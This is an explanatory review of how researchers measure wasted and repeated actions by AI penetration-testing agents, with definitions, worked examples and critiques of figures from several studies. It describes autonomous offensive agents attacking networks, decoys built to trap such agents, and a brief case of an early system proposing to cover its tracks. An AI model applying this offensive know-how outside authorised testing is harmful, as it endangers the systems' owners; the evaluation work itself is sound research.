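# Measuring wasted and redundant exploration by AI penetration-testing agents

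## What is a wasted action in an AI penetration test?

A penetration test is an authorised attack on an organisation's computers, carried out to find weaknesses, and ways of combining them, before a real intruder does. NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008), a handbook from the US standards institute, divides the work into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. During discovery the testers gather information about the network, and during the attack they try to break in using what they found. These two phases form a loop because each machine the testers break into can show them parts of the network they could not see before.

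Researchers have been using large language models for this work since 2023. Early systems only advised a human, who typed the commands and relayed the results, but later ones run the commands themselves. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 81 papers, including two from 2023 and 66 from 2025 and the first half of 2026.

Many actions an AI penetration-testing agent takes on a test network bring it no closer to its goal. For example, it rescans a machine, tries an exploit on a program that doesn't have the flaw, or searches a server that holds nothing useful. Deciding which actions to count as wasted is difficult because researchers use "redundant", "irrelevant" and "unproductive" to mean several different things.

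### How an agent works through a network

A penetration-testing agent is a language model that chooses and runs tools in a loop to break into a network it is authorised to test. The model starts with a text that states the goal and the rules. It writes a command, and a program around the model runs it on a computer with access to the network and adds the output to the text. The model then reads the longer text and writes the next command. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025), a study of attacks on networks of 22 to 50 machines, describes human attack teams as following a similar loop, in which they decide on a task, execute it, update what they know and control, and repeat until they reach their goals or run out of time.

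An action is one command or tool call, and a trajectory is the ordered record of a run's actions and their outputs. Not every study counts in these units. In the system Singer and colleagues built, for example, the model names a whole task, such as scanning a network, and other programs turn the task into commands.

A host is a computer on the network. A service is a program on a host that answers requests from other machines, such as a web server or a database. A scan sends probes across the network to find out which hosts are active and which services they run. An exploit is a program or script that takes advantage of a specific flaw. A credential is whatever a service accepts as proof of identity, typically a username with a password or key. Lateral movement is moving from one host to another inside a network. MITRE's *Lateral Movement*, an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' techniques,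 notes that it often requires the attacker to explore the network to find the target.

AI penetration-testing agents usually work in black-box tests, where the tester starts with no knowledge of the target's internal logic or layout (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Hackers or Hallucinators?*). Some blind exploration is therefore part of the job.

### A map of the possible attacks

To judge that an action led nowhere, an evaluator needs a map of where actions can lead, and the standard map is the attack graph. *Efficient Attack Graph Analysis through Approximate Inference* (Muñoz-González, Sgandurra and colleagues, 2016) defines it as a tuple (S, τ, S₀, Sₜ). S is the set of states, τ ⊆ S × S is the set of permitted moves (edges) from one state to another, S₀ is the set of states where an attack can begin, and Sₜ is the set of goal states. For an agent, a state is what it has access to and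 what it knows, and an edge is an action, or a short series of actions, that changes this. A goal-reaching path is a sequence of edges from the starting state to a goal state.

Graphs that list every state of the whole network grow exponentially with the number of machines and flaws. Muñoz-González and colleagues therefore describe a more compact kind, which records only what each exploit requires and what it yields. It relies on the assumption that attackers never lose a privilege, under which gaining the same access again changes nothing.

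The rest of the definitions use a small example. A network has two web servers, A and B, and a database behind them. Both web servers have the same exploitable flaw, but only B holds a file with the database's password. The goal is to copy the data. The only goal-reaching path is to find B with a scan, exploit it, read the file, log in to the database, and copy the data. This is a much smaller version of a test network that Singer and colleagues modelled on the 2017 breach of the credit bureau Equifax, in which the attackers found the passwords to 48 databases on one web server.

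The five steps, written out as commands, would be a reference solution, which is a sequence of actions that evaluators prepare in advance and that reaches the goal. Singer and colleagues wrote one by hand for each network they analysed and saved the output of every command so they could search an agent's trajectory for the same results. A reference solution is a weaker standard than a complete attack graph because it shows one way in and there may be others. Singer and colleagues report that most of their networks have only one way in, and they checked by hand for any they had missed.

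### Four kinds of waste

An **off-path action** matches no edge on any path to the goal, judged with full knowledge of the network. The off-path share is the proportion of all actions in a run that are off-path. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) describes an early form of this judgement in a study of three language models in penetration testing. The researchers compared what the models proposed with a standard walkthrough of each target and treated anything outside the walkthrough as unnecessary. Singer and colleagues similarly sort an agent's tasks into relevant and irrelevant ones, using a rule based on the name of the command and the host on which it ran.

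A strict repeat is an action or task done again with the same objective. *The Cognitive Bandwidth Bottleneck* (2025), which concerns agents in general, offers a usable test: the action must be identical or functionally equivalent to an earlier one, come after the environment has already given negative feedback, and not advance the task. One of its examples is opening the same empty drawer again. In penetration testing, one cause of repeats is lost information. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes runs in which the agent had lost track of credentials from early in the test by the time it needed them, and had to discover them again.

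A loose return is broader than a strict repeat and covers any return to a host or service the agent has already examined. An agent that goes back to a login page with a newly found password makes a loose return but not a strict repeat. The two should be counted separately because a good attacker makes many loose returns.

A **dead end** is a host, service or line of attack from which the goal cannot be reached, like server A. The term can mislead because it is also used for services where an agent has merely made no progress. *CTFExplorer* (Rani, Milner and colleagues, 2026) describes a test environment of 40 web services, each with a hidden string (a "flag") that proves a successful break-in. Its agent system labels a service a dead end after a set number of attempts without a finding of at least medium severity. But every service has a flag, so none of them is a dead end in the first sense.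 The label may be a sensible reason for the agent to leave, but it gives little information about the network.

A **failed execution** is an attempt at the right action that the agent carries out incorrectly. Deng and colleagues identify these from trajectories in which the model generates the correct approach but then issues a malformed command or uses the wrong syntax for a tool. Singer and colleagues also distinguish incorrectly executed tasks from irrelevant ones.

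The example network shows how the four overlap:

| Action | Off-path | Repeat | Dead end | Failed execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search A's files for a password | yes | no | yes | no |
| Search A's files again | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Delete the command history on the attacking machine | yes | no | no | no |
| Scan B again after losing the first result | no | yes | no | no |
| Exploit B with a mistyped parameter | no | no | no | yes |
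| Send the same mistyped exploit again | no | yes | no | yes |

The six actions have ten labels between them, so adding up the four kinds of waste would overcount the total. Work on a dead end is always off-path, but off-path work is not always on a dead end. The third row is a real case. Singer and colleagues often saw PentestGPT, one of the early advisory systems, propose covering its tracks on the attacker's own computer, which is not a line of attack. Repeats and failed executions can both be on the path, so a study that reports only off-path actions misses an agent that scans the right server five times.

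The "depth-first trap" described in *MazeRunner* (2026) applies across the table. As the record of failed attempts at one task grows, the model increasingly sticks to that task and keeps generating redundant attempts. This is called fixation when the model keeps trying small variations on a failing tactic without changing its approach. A search for identical commands will not find fixation, because each command differs slightly from the one before. The tactic may be aimed at a dead end, or at the right server with the wrong tool.

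### Useless and avoidable are different judgements

All four labels describe what an action achieved, not whether the agent should have known better. The test network modelled on Equifax illustrates the difference. Singer and colleagues' system, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 as the planner, scanned the outer network, found two vulnerable web servers and broke into one, which gave no further access. It then broke into the other, found credentials there and used them to reach the databases. A full map of the network shows that the first break-in contributed nothing. But both servers ran the same flawed software, and the designers had put the credentials on one of them at random, so any planner had only an even chance of choosing the right server first.

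An evaluator therefore makes two judgements about an action. The first is whether it contributed anything, which the evaluator decides in hindsight, with the whole network in view and regardless of what the agent had read. The second is whether it was avoidable, which depends on what the agent could know when it chose the action. Necessary exploration is the off-path effort that even the best possible plan would be expected to require, given that knowledge. Avoidable exploration is any off-path or repeated effort beyond that. The first search of server A is necessary, but a second search is avoidable if the result of the first is still in the agent's text.

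Judging actions in hindsight also undervalues the information gained from failed attempts. By ruling out A, the system learned that the credentials, if they existed, were probably on B, and an attacker who doesn't already know the network has to get such information somehow. NIST's guide tells human testers to work this way, trying another vulnerability they have discovered if an attack on one proves impossible.

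Even repeats are not always avoidable. NIST notes that discovery results are seldom completely accurate. A scan misses hosts that are switched off, and firewalls can hide others. A second scan of the same addresses from a newly captured machine inside the network may show services that the first could not, in which case it has a different objective and is not a strict repeat. An evaluator cannot distinguish such a scan from forgetfulness by the text of the command alone, and must also check which machine the agent was working from and what it had already read.

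The opposite error is also possible. A blind guess that happens to hit the right server counts as on-path, even though it was no better a choice than a blind guess that missed. In a single run, this kind of luck can make an agent look better or worse than it is, and it evens out only over many runs.

### Why success rates and step counts are not enough

Most published evaluations ignore wasted actions. He et al. conclude that binary measures of success dominate the benchmarks and obscure how an agent reached its result. An agent that reaches a goal in 10 actions gets the same success rate as one that takes 200. Some benchmarks report the chance that at least one of three or five attempts succeeds, so their scores also leave out the effort in failed attempts.

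Rani and colleagues' results show the effect on a small scale. They measure exploration efficiency as the ratio of solved to explored targets. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 each captured seven correct flags out of 40, but GPT-5.2 explored all 40 services, for an efficiency of 17.5%, while Claude Opus 4.5 explored 31, for an efficiency of 22.6%.

Waste is usually measured indirectly, by how long the agent took. Peng and colleagues list several versions of this measure. Average Episodes counts the rounds of a planning agent, Average Steps counts the rounds of the agents that carry out its plans, and Interaction Numbers counts the exchanges with the language model. Other measures include tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) and elapsed time. Lower values are generally considered better, because fewer steps are taken to mean less redundancy.

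That reading is reasonable when comparing two agents that both succeed on the same network. If the shortest solution has 10 actions, an agent that took 200 spent most of them on something else. But the count doesn't show whether the other 190 were unlucky searches, repeated scans or typing errors, and it combines necessary exploration with avoidable exploration.

Action counts can mislead when compared across networks and systems. The Equifax-like network requires 246 tasks before an attacker has all the critical data, while Deng and colleagues put the typical challenge in XBOW, a popular set of 104 web exercises, at one to three steps. An agent that took 250 steps would be close to the minimum on the Equifax-like network but would have wasted nearly all of them on a typical XBOW challenge. What counts as one action also varies between systems. A planner in Singer and colleagues' system can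 write a single function that scans every outer network in turn, where another agent would issue a command for each. An agent that gives up early can also look efficient. On the multi-host networks, PentestGPT stopped after at most six commands and reached none of the goals.

Peng and colleagues also list behavioural measures that are more closely related to wasted actions. One is the command error rate, which counts only failed executions. Another is the backtrack rate, which is how often an agent abandons a branch and goes back. They treat a high backtrack rate as a good sign because it shows the agent leaving unproductive branches. That is reasonable, but an agent that keeps entering bad branches will also backtrack often. Without a map of the network, we can't tell from a high rate which is happening.

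## What share of an agent's actions lies on no path to the goal?

An evaluator with a map of the network can measure the share of an agent's actions that lie on no path to the goal. This off-path share is easy to define, but its value depends on how the evaluator draws the map and matches the agent's commands to it. Published figures for this and similar measures range from 9% to 90%, and some of that spread comes from differences in the methods rather than the agents.

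### From a map to a percentage

The evaluator builds the attack graph, keeps the edges that lie on some path from the start to the goal, matches each action to a kept edge, and divides:

off-path share = actions that match no kept edge ÷ all actions in the run

Two searches find the edges to keep. One runs forward from the starting state and collects every state the attacker can reach. The other runs backward from the goal and collects every state from which the attacker can reach the goal. An edge stays if it begins in the forward set and ends in the backward set.

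This test misses useless actions when each state records everything the attacker holds. In the example network from the previous section, web server B holds the database password and its twin, A, holds nothing. Breaking into A puts the attacker in a new state, "has A", from which the attacker can still break into B and reach the database. The break-in at A therefore lies on a path to the goal. Almost any other useless action does too, so the off-path share drops towards zero for every agent. To prevent this, the evaluator should keep only minimal paths, which stop working if the attacker leaves out any step. A path through A is not minimal, because the attacker can skip A.

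A minimal path has no step that the attacker could skip, but it need not be the shortest path. If a network has one way in that takes five steps and another that takes nine, both are minimal as long as neither has a step to spare. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines a stricter measure for agents in general, the redundancy rate, which is the share of actions that appear in no optimal trajectory. If "optimal" means shortest, an agent that took the nine-step way in would score badly even though it needed every step. Penetration tests are meant to find ways in, so it makes little sense to count a working one as waste.

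Matching actions to edges takes more work than searching the graph, because a trajectory is made up of typed commands, while the graph contains abstract moves. Strictly, an action matches an edge only if the agent is in the state where the edge begins and is attempting that move. Logging in to the database is on the path once the agent has the password. Trying a guessed password before then uses the same program on the same machine but matches no edge. To tell the two apart, an evaluator has to track what the agent knew throughout the run.

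### Scans need a place on the map

In the simplest attack graphs, a state lists only the machines and accounts that the attacker controls. A scan changes none of these, so it corresponds to no edge and counts as off-path. In the five-step attack on the example network, two steps change only what the attacker knows: finding B with a scan and reading the password file. Such a graph would therefore give the attack an off-path share of 40%, even though none of its steps is wasted.

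The states must therefore include knowledge. Singer and colleagues do this by treating "found the correct vulnerability" as a state alongside "gained access to a server". In *Staying on the Attack Path*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built their whole graph out of knowledge. Its nodes are verified facts about the target, and its edges are the agent's intentions to explore further from one or more of those facts. But this graph is the agent's memory and grows as the agent learns, so it cannot replace the evaluator's map. It includes unsuccessful explorations and omits any route the agent never found.

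A fact belongs on a path only if a later step requires it. No step requires knowing that server A holds no password, so the search of A remains off-path.

The share also depends on how much each action covers. An agent that scans fifty machines with one command takes one on-path action. If it scans them one at a time, it learns the same things, but every scan of a machine that isn't on any minimal path counts as off-path.

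### A run of 20 actions

Suppose the example network also has a file server, next to the database, that holds nothing of use. An agent attacks the network as follows:

| Action | What the agent does | On the path | Advances the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scans the outer network and finds A and B | yes | yes |
| 2 | Scans A for flaws | no | no |
| 3 | Breaks into A | no | no |
| 4–7 | Searches three folders on A, then tries to gain administrator rights there | no | no |
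| 8 | Scans A for flaws again | no | no |
| 9 | Scans B for flaws | yes | yes |
| 10 | Tries to break into B, with a mistyped parameter | yes | no |
| 11 | Breaks into B | yes | yes |
| 12 | Scans the inner network from B and finds the file server and the database | yes | yes |
| 13 | Scans the file server for flaws | no | no |
| 14–16 | Tries a guest login, common passwords and an exploit on the file server | no | no |
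| 17 | Scans the inner network again | yes | no |
| 18–20 | Reads the password file on B, logs in to the database, copies the data | yes | yes |

Seven actions on server A and four on the file server are off-path, so the off-path share is 11 ÷ 20, or 55%. The mistyped break-in and the second scan of the inner network were on the path but achieved nothing. Including these two, 13 of the 20 actions, or 65%, did not advance the attack.

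Actions 8 and 17 are strict repeats, which are 10% of the actions. Action 11 is not a repeat of action 10, because the agent corrected the mistake. Action 8 is also off-path, so it is counted twice, and the 55% off-path, 5% failed executions and 10% repeats add up to 70% rather than 65%.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* also defines trajectory efficiency, the length of the shortest successful trajectory divided by the length of the agent's own. Here that is 7 ÷ 20, or 35%, and the remaining 65% is the share of actions that did not advance the attack. This measure takes much less work, because the evaluator needs only the length of the shortest solution and can skip the matching. But it doesn't show that most of the loss came from visiting the wrong machines and very little from typing errors. It also has no clear meaning for a run that fails, and most runs in the studies below failed.

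### Early comparisons with walkthroughs

The previous section's comparison of three language models with standard walkthroughs comes from the paper that introduced PentestGPT (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2023). The researchers divided the solutions to 13 practice machines into 182 subtasks. Three certified penetration testers then attacked the machines independently and wrote up what they did, and the researchers adjusted the subtasks because some machines had more than one valid solution. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard proposed each step, and a human expert carried it out exactly as written, even when it was plainly wrong.

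The researchers divided the record of each attempt into subtasks in the same way and looked for subtasks that were not in the walkthrough. The most common was guessing passwords by brute force, which the models proposed 235 times. Exploits for publicly known flaws came next (81 times), followed by SQL injection, an attack on a website's database queries (51), and command injection, an attempt to make a web application run the attacker's commands (37). The researchers suspect that the models propose brute force so often because it appears in many reports of real incidents. They add that human testers also try the other three early on, so some of these attempts were reasonable.

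These counts can't be converted into an off-path share because the paper doesn't give the total number of operations. They can also mislead on their own. GPT-4 had the most unnecessary operations across the four categories, with 144 against 136 for GPT-3.5 and 124 for Bard, but it also completed 95 of the 182 subtasks, about twice as many as either of the others. It probably had the most opportunities to go wrong because it got furthest.

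### The count by Singer and colleagues

Singer and colleagues do give percentages. Their attack graph has the same four parts as the one in the previous section, but a successful path must pass through every goal state rather than just one. On the network modelled on the Equifax breach, that means copying the data from all 48 databases. Each edge stands for a sequence of commands. A command is a function that maps a host, a command name and parameters to an output. The reference solution is a minimal sequence of commands.

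They then classified an agent's task as irrelevant if no command in the reference solution had the same name and host as the task's command. They inspected the commands by hand to make sure none belonged to a valid solution they had overlooked. They counted a remaining task as correctly implemented if it had the right parameters and no syntax errors.

They applied this to the best of the existing systems they tested, which they call ExpertPromptShell. In it, a model types shell commands, guided by a prompt that the researchers wrote with an expert at an AI company. They ran it with Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Because the analysis took so much manual work, they limited it to the two networks where the system did best, the Equifax-like one and a chain of 25 hosts in which each host holds the credentials for another. Across the models and both networks, 47–90% of tasks were irrelevant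 and 6–41% were wrongly implemented.

These are the most detailed figures available for attacks on whole networks, but the paper is inconsistent about their unit. The main text gives the 47–90% as a share of commands, while a figure caption gives it as a share of tasks. The paper defines a task as a sequence of commands that reaches a state in the attack graph, so a stray command, which reaches no such state, belongs to no task. Suppose an agent completes ten useful tasks of three commands each and issues ten stray commands. Its off-path share is 10 ÷ 40, or 25%, if the evaluator counts everything in commands, but 10 ÷ 20, or 50%, if the evaluator counts the useful work in tasks and the stray work in commands.

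The 6–41% range for wrongly implemented tasks has a similar problem. It is a share of the relevant tasks in the main text but a share of all tasks in the caption. If half of an agent's tasks are irrelevant and its reported rate of wrong implementation is 40%, then 30% of its tasks are both relevant and correct under the main text's definition, but only 10% are under the caption's.

The choice of networks also affects what the figures measure. In the chain, all 25 hosts hold data that the attacker wants. In the Equifax-like network, the full attack requires 49 of the 50 hosts, all except one web server. An agent had little chance of choosing a useless machine, so most of the irrelevant tasks must have been wrong techniques tried on useful machines. This fits the paper's examples, which are guessing passwords for remote logins, looking for misconfigured files, and attacking services that had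 no exploitable flaw. A real company network has many machines that don't help an attacker reach the goal, and the same agents might well do worse there.

Giving up early makes an agent look better than it is on this measure too. In one run, the agent system CAI used nine commands to find the outer web servers, tried three unrelated exploits and stopped. If the first nine commands count as on-path, only 25% of its actions were off-path.

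Singer and colleagues did not apply the rule to their own system, which reached at least one critical asset in 37 of 40 networks, against 3 for ExpertPromptShell. But the detour described in the previous section, where the system broke into the useless web server first, shows how much the length of a run affects the off-path share. The attack took roughly six high-level tasks up to the theft of data from the first database. One of them was the useless break-in, so the off-path share was about 17%. The complete attack took 246 tasks, so the same break-in made up only about 0.4% of it. The share fell because copying 48 databases added many repetitive tasks to the total, not because the planner made a smaller mistake.

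### What the rule gets wrong

We can test the rule on the run of 20 actions, where the right answer is 55%. Suppose the agent uses one scanning tool throughout, and attacks the web servers from its own machine and the inner network from B. The rule compares command names and the hosts where the commands run. It correctly flags the four actions on A (4–7), because no reference command runs there, and the three attempts to get into the file server (14–16), because no reference command of that kind runs on B.

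Actions 2, 3, 8 and 13 count as relevant because each uses one of the reference solution's tools on one of its hosts. Only their targets are wrong, and the rule ignores parameters such as the target. The share of actions on no path to the goal therefore comes out as 7 ÷ 20, or 35%, instead of 55%.

The four missing actions fail the later check on parameters, so they count as wrongly implemented, together with the one real typing error. That makes 5 of the 13 "relevant" actions, or 38%, wrongly implemented in a run where the agent made only one mistake of execution. Some of the 6–41% that Singer and colleagues report may have arisen this way, though probably not much, because their networks contain few useless machines. On a network with many useless machines, the rule would understate the off-path share considerably. It also catches few off-path actions when an agent does everything through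 a general-purpose program. If the reference solution runs a Python script on the attacking machine, every Python script the agent runs there has the right name and host.

The rule can also count useful actions as waste. If an agent uses a different scanner from the one in the reference solution, its scans can be marked as off-path, and only the inspection by hand can correct this. A more serious error occurs when the agent takes a valid route that the evaluators did not know about. Suppose the file server in the example holds a forgotten backup of the database. If all four actions there were steps towards that backup, the off-path share would fall from 55% to 35%, even though the agent had done nothing differently.

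Attempts to have software find all the routes have so far produced poor results. Stevanovic and Wachter (2026), in *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting*, fed the findings of three scanners into MulVAL, a program that derives attack graphs by logical deduction, using rules that language models had helped to write. They tested this on 54 web challenges and compared the resulting paths with the types of flaw that each challenge requires. MulVAL found a path to a goal in every challenge, and the whole process typically took less than half a minute. But in 24 of the 54 challenges (44.4%), no path contained any of the required types of flaw. On average, 83.9% of a challenge's paths contained none of the required types.

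The 83.9% is a share of the paths on a map, not of an agent's actions, so it is not comparable to the 47–90% from Singer and colleagues. But if an evaluator used such a map to judge an agent, then in the 24 challenges with no match, an agent that found and exploited the intended flaw would be counted as off-path when it did so. In most of the others, an agent could follow a path that exists only on the map and be counted as on course.

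Stevanovic and Wachter also warn against treating all unmatched paths as errors, because some may be attacks that would work even though they match none of the flaws a person listed for the challenge. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on web applications and company-like networks, likewise notes that its scoring may undercount valid alternative paths. According to *MazeRunner*, the recent model Kimi K3 has found attack paths that are missing from the official solutions of practice machines. If stronger models do this more often, comparing them with a fixed reference solution will increasingly overstate their waste.

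Every action on a decoy is off-path because the defender built it to lead nowhere, so these actions can be counted without a complete map. *AgentSnare* (2026) describes a defence that lures penetration-testing agents into a fake target. Its measures include the share of all tool calls that go to the decoy and the share of calls after the agent first enters that stay there. This method gives only a lower limit on waste because it leaves out wasted actions on real machines. Results from a trap designed to hold an agent's attention are also weak evidence of how the agent would behave on an ordinary network.

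### Newer counts

The models in the count by Singer and colleagues date from 2024 and 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since. *MazeRunner* comes closest to updating that count. It reports how many commands were "invalid" in attacks on ten practice machines released between February and April 2026. The paper compares three systems: its own, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, and PentestGPT-V2, a successor to PentestGPT that works without a human. Each ran with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and with DeepSeek-V3.2.

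Invalid commands only partly overlap with off-path actions. The definition of an invalid command has eight parts, and only one of them, severe deviation from the known solution, concerns the path as a whole. The others include repeated scans, commands that contradict what the agent has already learned, continued attempts after three failures of the same exploit, tool errors, and carrying on as if a failed step had succeeded. The measure therefore counts repeats and failed executions on the path, which an off-path share leaves out. It does not count new, sensible-looking commands that lead nowhere, unless the deviation is severe.

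One run shows how lenient this measure can be. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the study's system issued 128 commands against a machine called DevArea, and only 12 (9%) were invalid. But it completed 4 of the 15 subtasks within the token limit, so the other 116 commands were probably not all steps on a minimal path.

Single runs range from 7 invalid commands out of 79 (9%) to 281 out of 390 (72%). Adding up the ten machines for each combination of system and model gives a much narrower range:

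| System | With Claude Sonnet 4.5 | With DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| MazeRunner | 566 of 1,809 (31%) | 466 of 1,724 (27%) |
| Claude Code | 562 of 1,736 (32%) | 612 of 1,890 (32%) |
| PentestGPT-V2 | 1,086 of 3,243 (33%) | 1,090 of 2,737 (40%) |

These figures do not show that waste has fallen since the study by Singer and colleagues. The targets are single machines rather than networks, and the definitions of waste are broader in some ways and narrower in others.

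The share of invalid commands depends far more on the difficulty of the target than on the choice of system. On the two machines rated hard, 55% of all commands were invalid, compared with 26% on the eight rated easy or medium. No system completed more than 3 of the 21 or 22 subtasks on either hard machine with these two models. A stuck agent keeps issuing commands, few of which can be useful, so its share of wasted commands rises for as long as the evaluator lets it run. Two agents can be compared fairly on this measure only if they attack the same targets and stop under the same conditions.

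Neither study shows clearly whether newer models lose more effort to bad plans or to bad execution. *Where Cyber Agents Struggle* (Lohrasbi, Mamun and colleagues, 2026) separates the two, but it gives one main cause per run and does not count actions. Five language models judged the best run of each agent. In one scenario, a human expert had given the agents the correct list of subtasks, which ought to keep them on the path. The cause the judges most often assigned was faulty execution of a workable plan for Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, while they were split between execution and planning for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a second scenario, also with an expert's list, the most common cause was planning for both Claude models. This suggests that an agent can plan individual steps badly even when it has the correct list of subtasks.

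## How often do agents repeat scans and return to known hosts?

An off-path share leaves out repeats on the path, so repeats must be counted separately. Published counts of repeats vary even more than off-path shares do. One recent study found no repeated tasks in 20 runs of an AI agent, while another found that an automated scanner repeated itself on up to 51 of 60 steps. Much of the difference comes from how each study decides whether two actions are the same.

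### When are two actions the same?

The run of 20 actions from the previous section, in which the agent attacked web servers A and B and then the inner network, illustrates this. If the agent used a separate tool for each kind of step, four simple rules give these counts:

| An action is a repeat if an earlier one had the same... | Repeats | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|
| command | 2 | 10% |
| objective | 3 | 15% |
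| tool and target | 5 | 25% |
| host or network | 14 | 70% |

The identical commands are the second scans of A and of the inner network. Comparing objectives adds the second attempt to break into B, in which the agent corrected a typing mistake. Comparing tools and targets adds two of the three folder searches on A. The last rule counts almost every action, because thorough work on any machine takes several actions. If it counted only returns to a machine after work on another, its count would drop from 14 to 2.

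Under a fifth rule, an action is a repeat if its output contains nothing new. Both second scans clearly qualify. The folder searches on A are harder to classify, because learning that A holds no password is also information. This rule can be applied only after the action, since an agent cannot read the output before it acts.

The figure of 51 out of 60 comes from *The Fly That Stopped* (Moutesidis, 2026), which studied a web application scanner in which a fixed program, not a language model, chooses the actions. That was the worst case, and on five other targets the scanner repeated itself on 7 to 32 steps. A repeat means using the same tool on the same web address, whatever the tool's other settings, so testing one page with two different inputs counts as a repeat. Moutesidis therefore treats the result as a measure of repeated choices, not of redundant security work. Logging errors can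 also distort such a count. In earlier experiments with the same scanner, some tools recorded an empty address, which hid all their repeats.

Agents driven by language models also repeat identical scans. *Cyber-Agent-Flow* (Acosta, Nazim and colleagues, 2026) documents an agent that repeated network scans with unchanged settings while the earlier results were still valid. The paper looked at a single run, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

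### When is a repeat justified?

Repeating a scan or returning to a known host can be worthwhile after the agent gets a new password or captures another machine. It can also be worthwhile if the target has changed, such as when a service has restarted, or if the first result is in doubt.

*ATOBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard that last case is to judge. Agents built on five models tested a deliberately vulnerable web shop, and in half of the 450 runs a program between the agent and the shop falsified certain responses. In one task, an agent could read another customer's shopping basket, but the program made the basket look like the agent's own in the first two responses. The third response was genuine, so an agent that kept sending the same request got the true result. In another task, the program hid the evidence of an SQL injection every time it recognised one, so repeating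 the attack achieved nothing.

Chen and colleagues counted a request as a repeat if it had the same method, part of the site and family of attack as an earlier one, so small variations on a failing attack also counted. In the SQL injection task, the false responses added a median of 9 repeats and 14 actions to a run, and none of the 75 affected runs recovered the proof. After the first false response, an agent could not know which kind of deception it faced, so a second or third attempt could be reasonable, but a tenth would be hard to justify.

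A useful definition therefore has to compare what the agent had and knew as well as what it did. Write each action as a triple (o, a, k), where o is the objective, including the target, a is the access the action uses (the machine, account and credentials), and k is the agent's knowledge at that moment. A later action (o₂, a₂, k₂) is an avoidable repeat of an earlier one (o₁, a₁, k₁) if:

- o₂ = o₁ and a₂ = a₁, and
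- k₂ includes the earlier result and gives no reason to expect a different one.

A new password or a new position in the network changes a if the action uses it. A changed target or a doubtful first result affects k if the agent has seen some sign of it. Under this definition, the run of 20 actions contains two avoidable repeats, the second scans of A and of the inner network. The corrected break-in at B does not count as one because the agent had learned of its mistake.

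The definition does not require k₂ = k₁. An agent learns something from almost every output, so its knowledge is hardly ever the same twice, and a rule that compared all of it would find almost no repeats. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026), a study of agents in simulated worlds, does compare whole states, which makes sense where an agent can walk back into a room and find it unchanged. It counts an action as repeated from the third time the agent takes it in the same state. Agents still succeeded in 14 of the 44 household tasks with such repeats.

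Checking every pair of actions by hand takes a long time, but evaluators could adapt a faster method from research on coding agents. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (Hu, Jiang et al., 2026) splits each agent's run at every change to the code. If the agent repeats the same tests between two changes, all but one of those test runs count as waste. In one example, an agent ran a test eight times without changing the code and kept getting the same error. For a penetration test, the evaluator could split the run whenever the agent gains a credential or access to a machine. This is only an approximation, because if the agent gains a database password and then repeats a scan that doesn't use it, the repeated scan is wasted but wouldn't be counted.

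An evaluator must also decide whether the agent's knowledge includes everything the system has stored or only the text in the model's current context. If an earlier result is stored but no longer in the context, repeating the scan is a failure of memory, because the model can't detect the repeat but a better-designed system would have prevented it. If the result is still in the context, the repeat is a failure of judgement.

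### Strict and loose counts for two versions of PentestGPT

*Big Enough to Break Out* (Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues, 2026) examines whether memory loss makes penetration-testing agents repeat themselves. It tests two versions of PentestGPT. In the older one, the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 proposes commands, and a human operator runs them without changing the plan. The researchers cut the conversation to about forty messages, so earlier findings could drop out of it.

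The newer version works without a human and uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 as both a "Supervisor" that chooses the next task and an "Executor" that carries it out. A database keeps every task and finding, but at each step the Supervisor receives only part of it, mainly the open tasks and what they depend on, four recently closed tasks and six recent observations. PentestGPT's developers had noticed that some runs kept examining the same services instead of attacking them. They suggested that the Supervisor either was no longer shown what it had already covered or kept dividing the work into smaller pieces.

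The researchers counted the newer version's strict repeats and its loose returns to any attack surface, such as a service. They reviewed the cases in between by hand.

On three practice machines (Metasploitable 2, Bob and Tr0ll), the newer system succeeded in all 17 runs that the researchers included. The strict count was zero in every run, and the loose count was at most four per run. The agent had recorded new evidence before each return. Rani and colleagues also report low redundancy (0–4.8%) for their agents in CTFExplorer.

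The agent may have run the same scan twice even when the strict count is zero. The unit counted is a task, which can contain several tool calls, and each Executor starts in a fresh session. If one Executor repeats a scan that another ran for a different task, neither count includes it. This kind of repetition is common in coding agents. Hu and colleagues found that in about half the cases where Anthropic's Claude Code reread code it had already retrieved, the main agent was rereading what a helper agent had read, because the helpers passed on only summaries.

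The three machines also have public walkthroughs, which may be in the models' training data. An agent that has memorized a solution needs to explore less and has fewer occasions to go back, which alone could make its repeat count lower than on an unfamiliar network.

### The memory layer

To test whether forgetting was the problem, Lovelace and colleagues added a memory layer to both systems. In the newer one, a program copies each observation into a set of notes, and the Supervisor can consult them before it proposes more exploration. The Supervisor used them often. On Bob, it read at least one page of notes in 16 of 27 decisions. The results were as follows:

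| Target | Solved without memory | Solved with memory | Average decisions without memory | Average decisions with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metasploitable 2 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Bob | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 9.3 | 9.0 |
| Tr0ll | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 9.0 | 6.3 |

The layer could not improve the outcomes, because the system already solved every machine without it. The researchers do not credit the layer with the 30% drop in decisions on Tr0ll. Neither condition had any strict repeats on Tr0ll for the layer to prevent, and with three runs per condition the difference could easily be chance. The notes might have helped the Supervisor in some other way, but only more runs could show that.

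The Executor could read the notes at first during testing. In one task, it spent so many turns looking things up in them that it ran out of turns one step short of full control of the machine. The researchers then limited the notes to the Supervisor.

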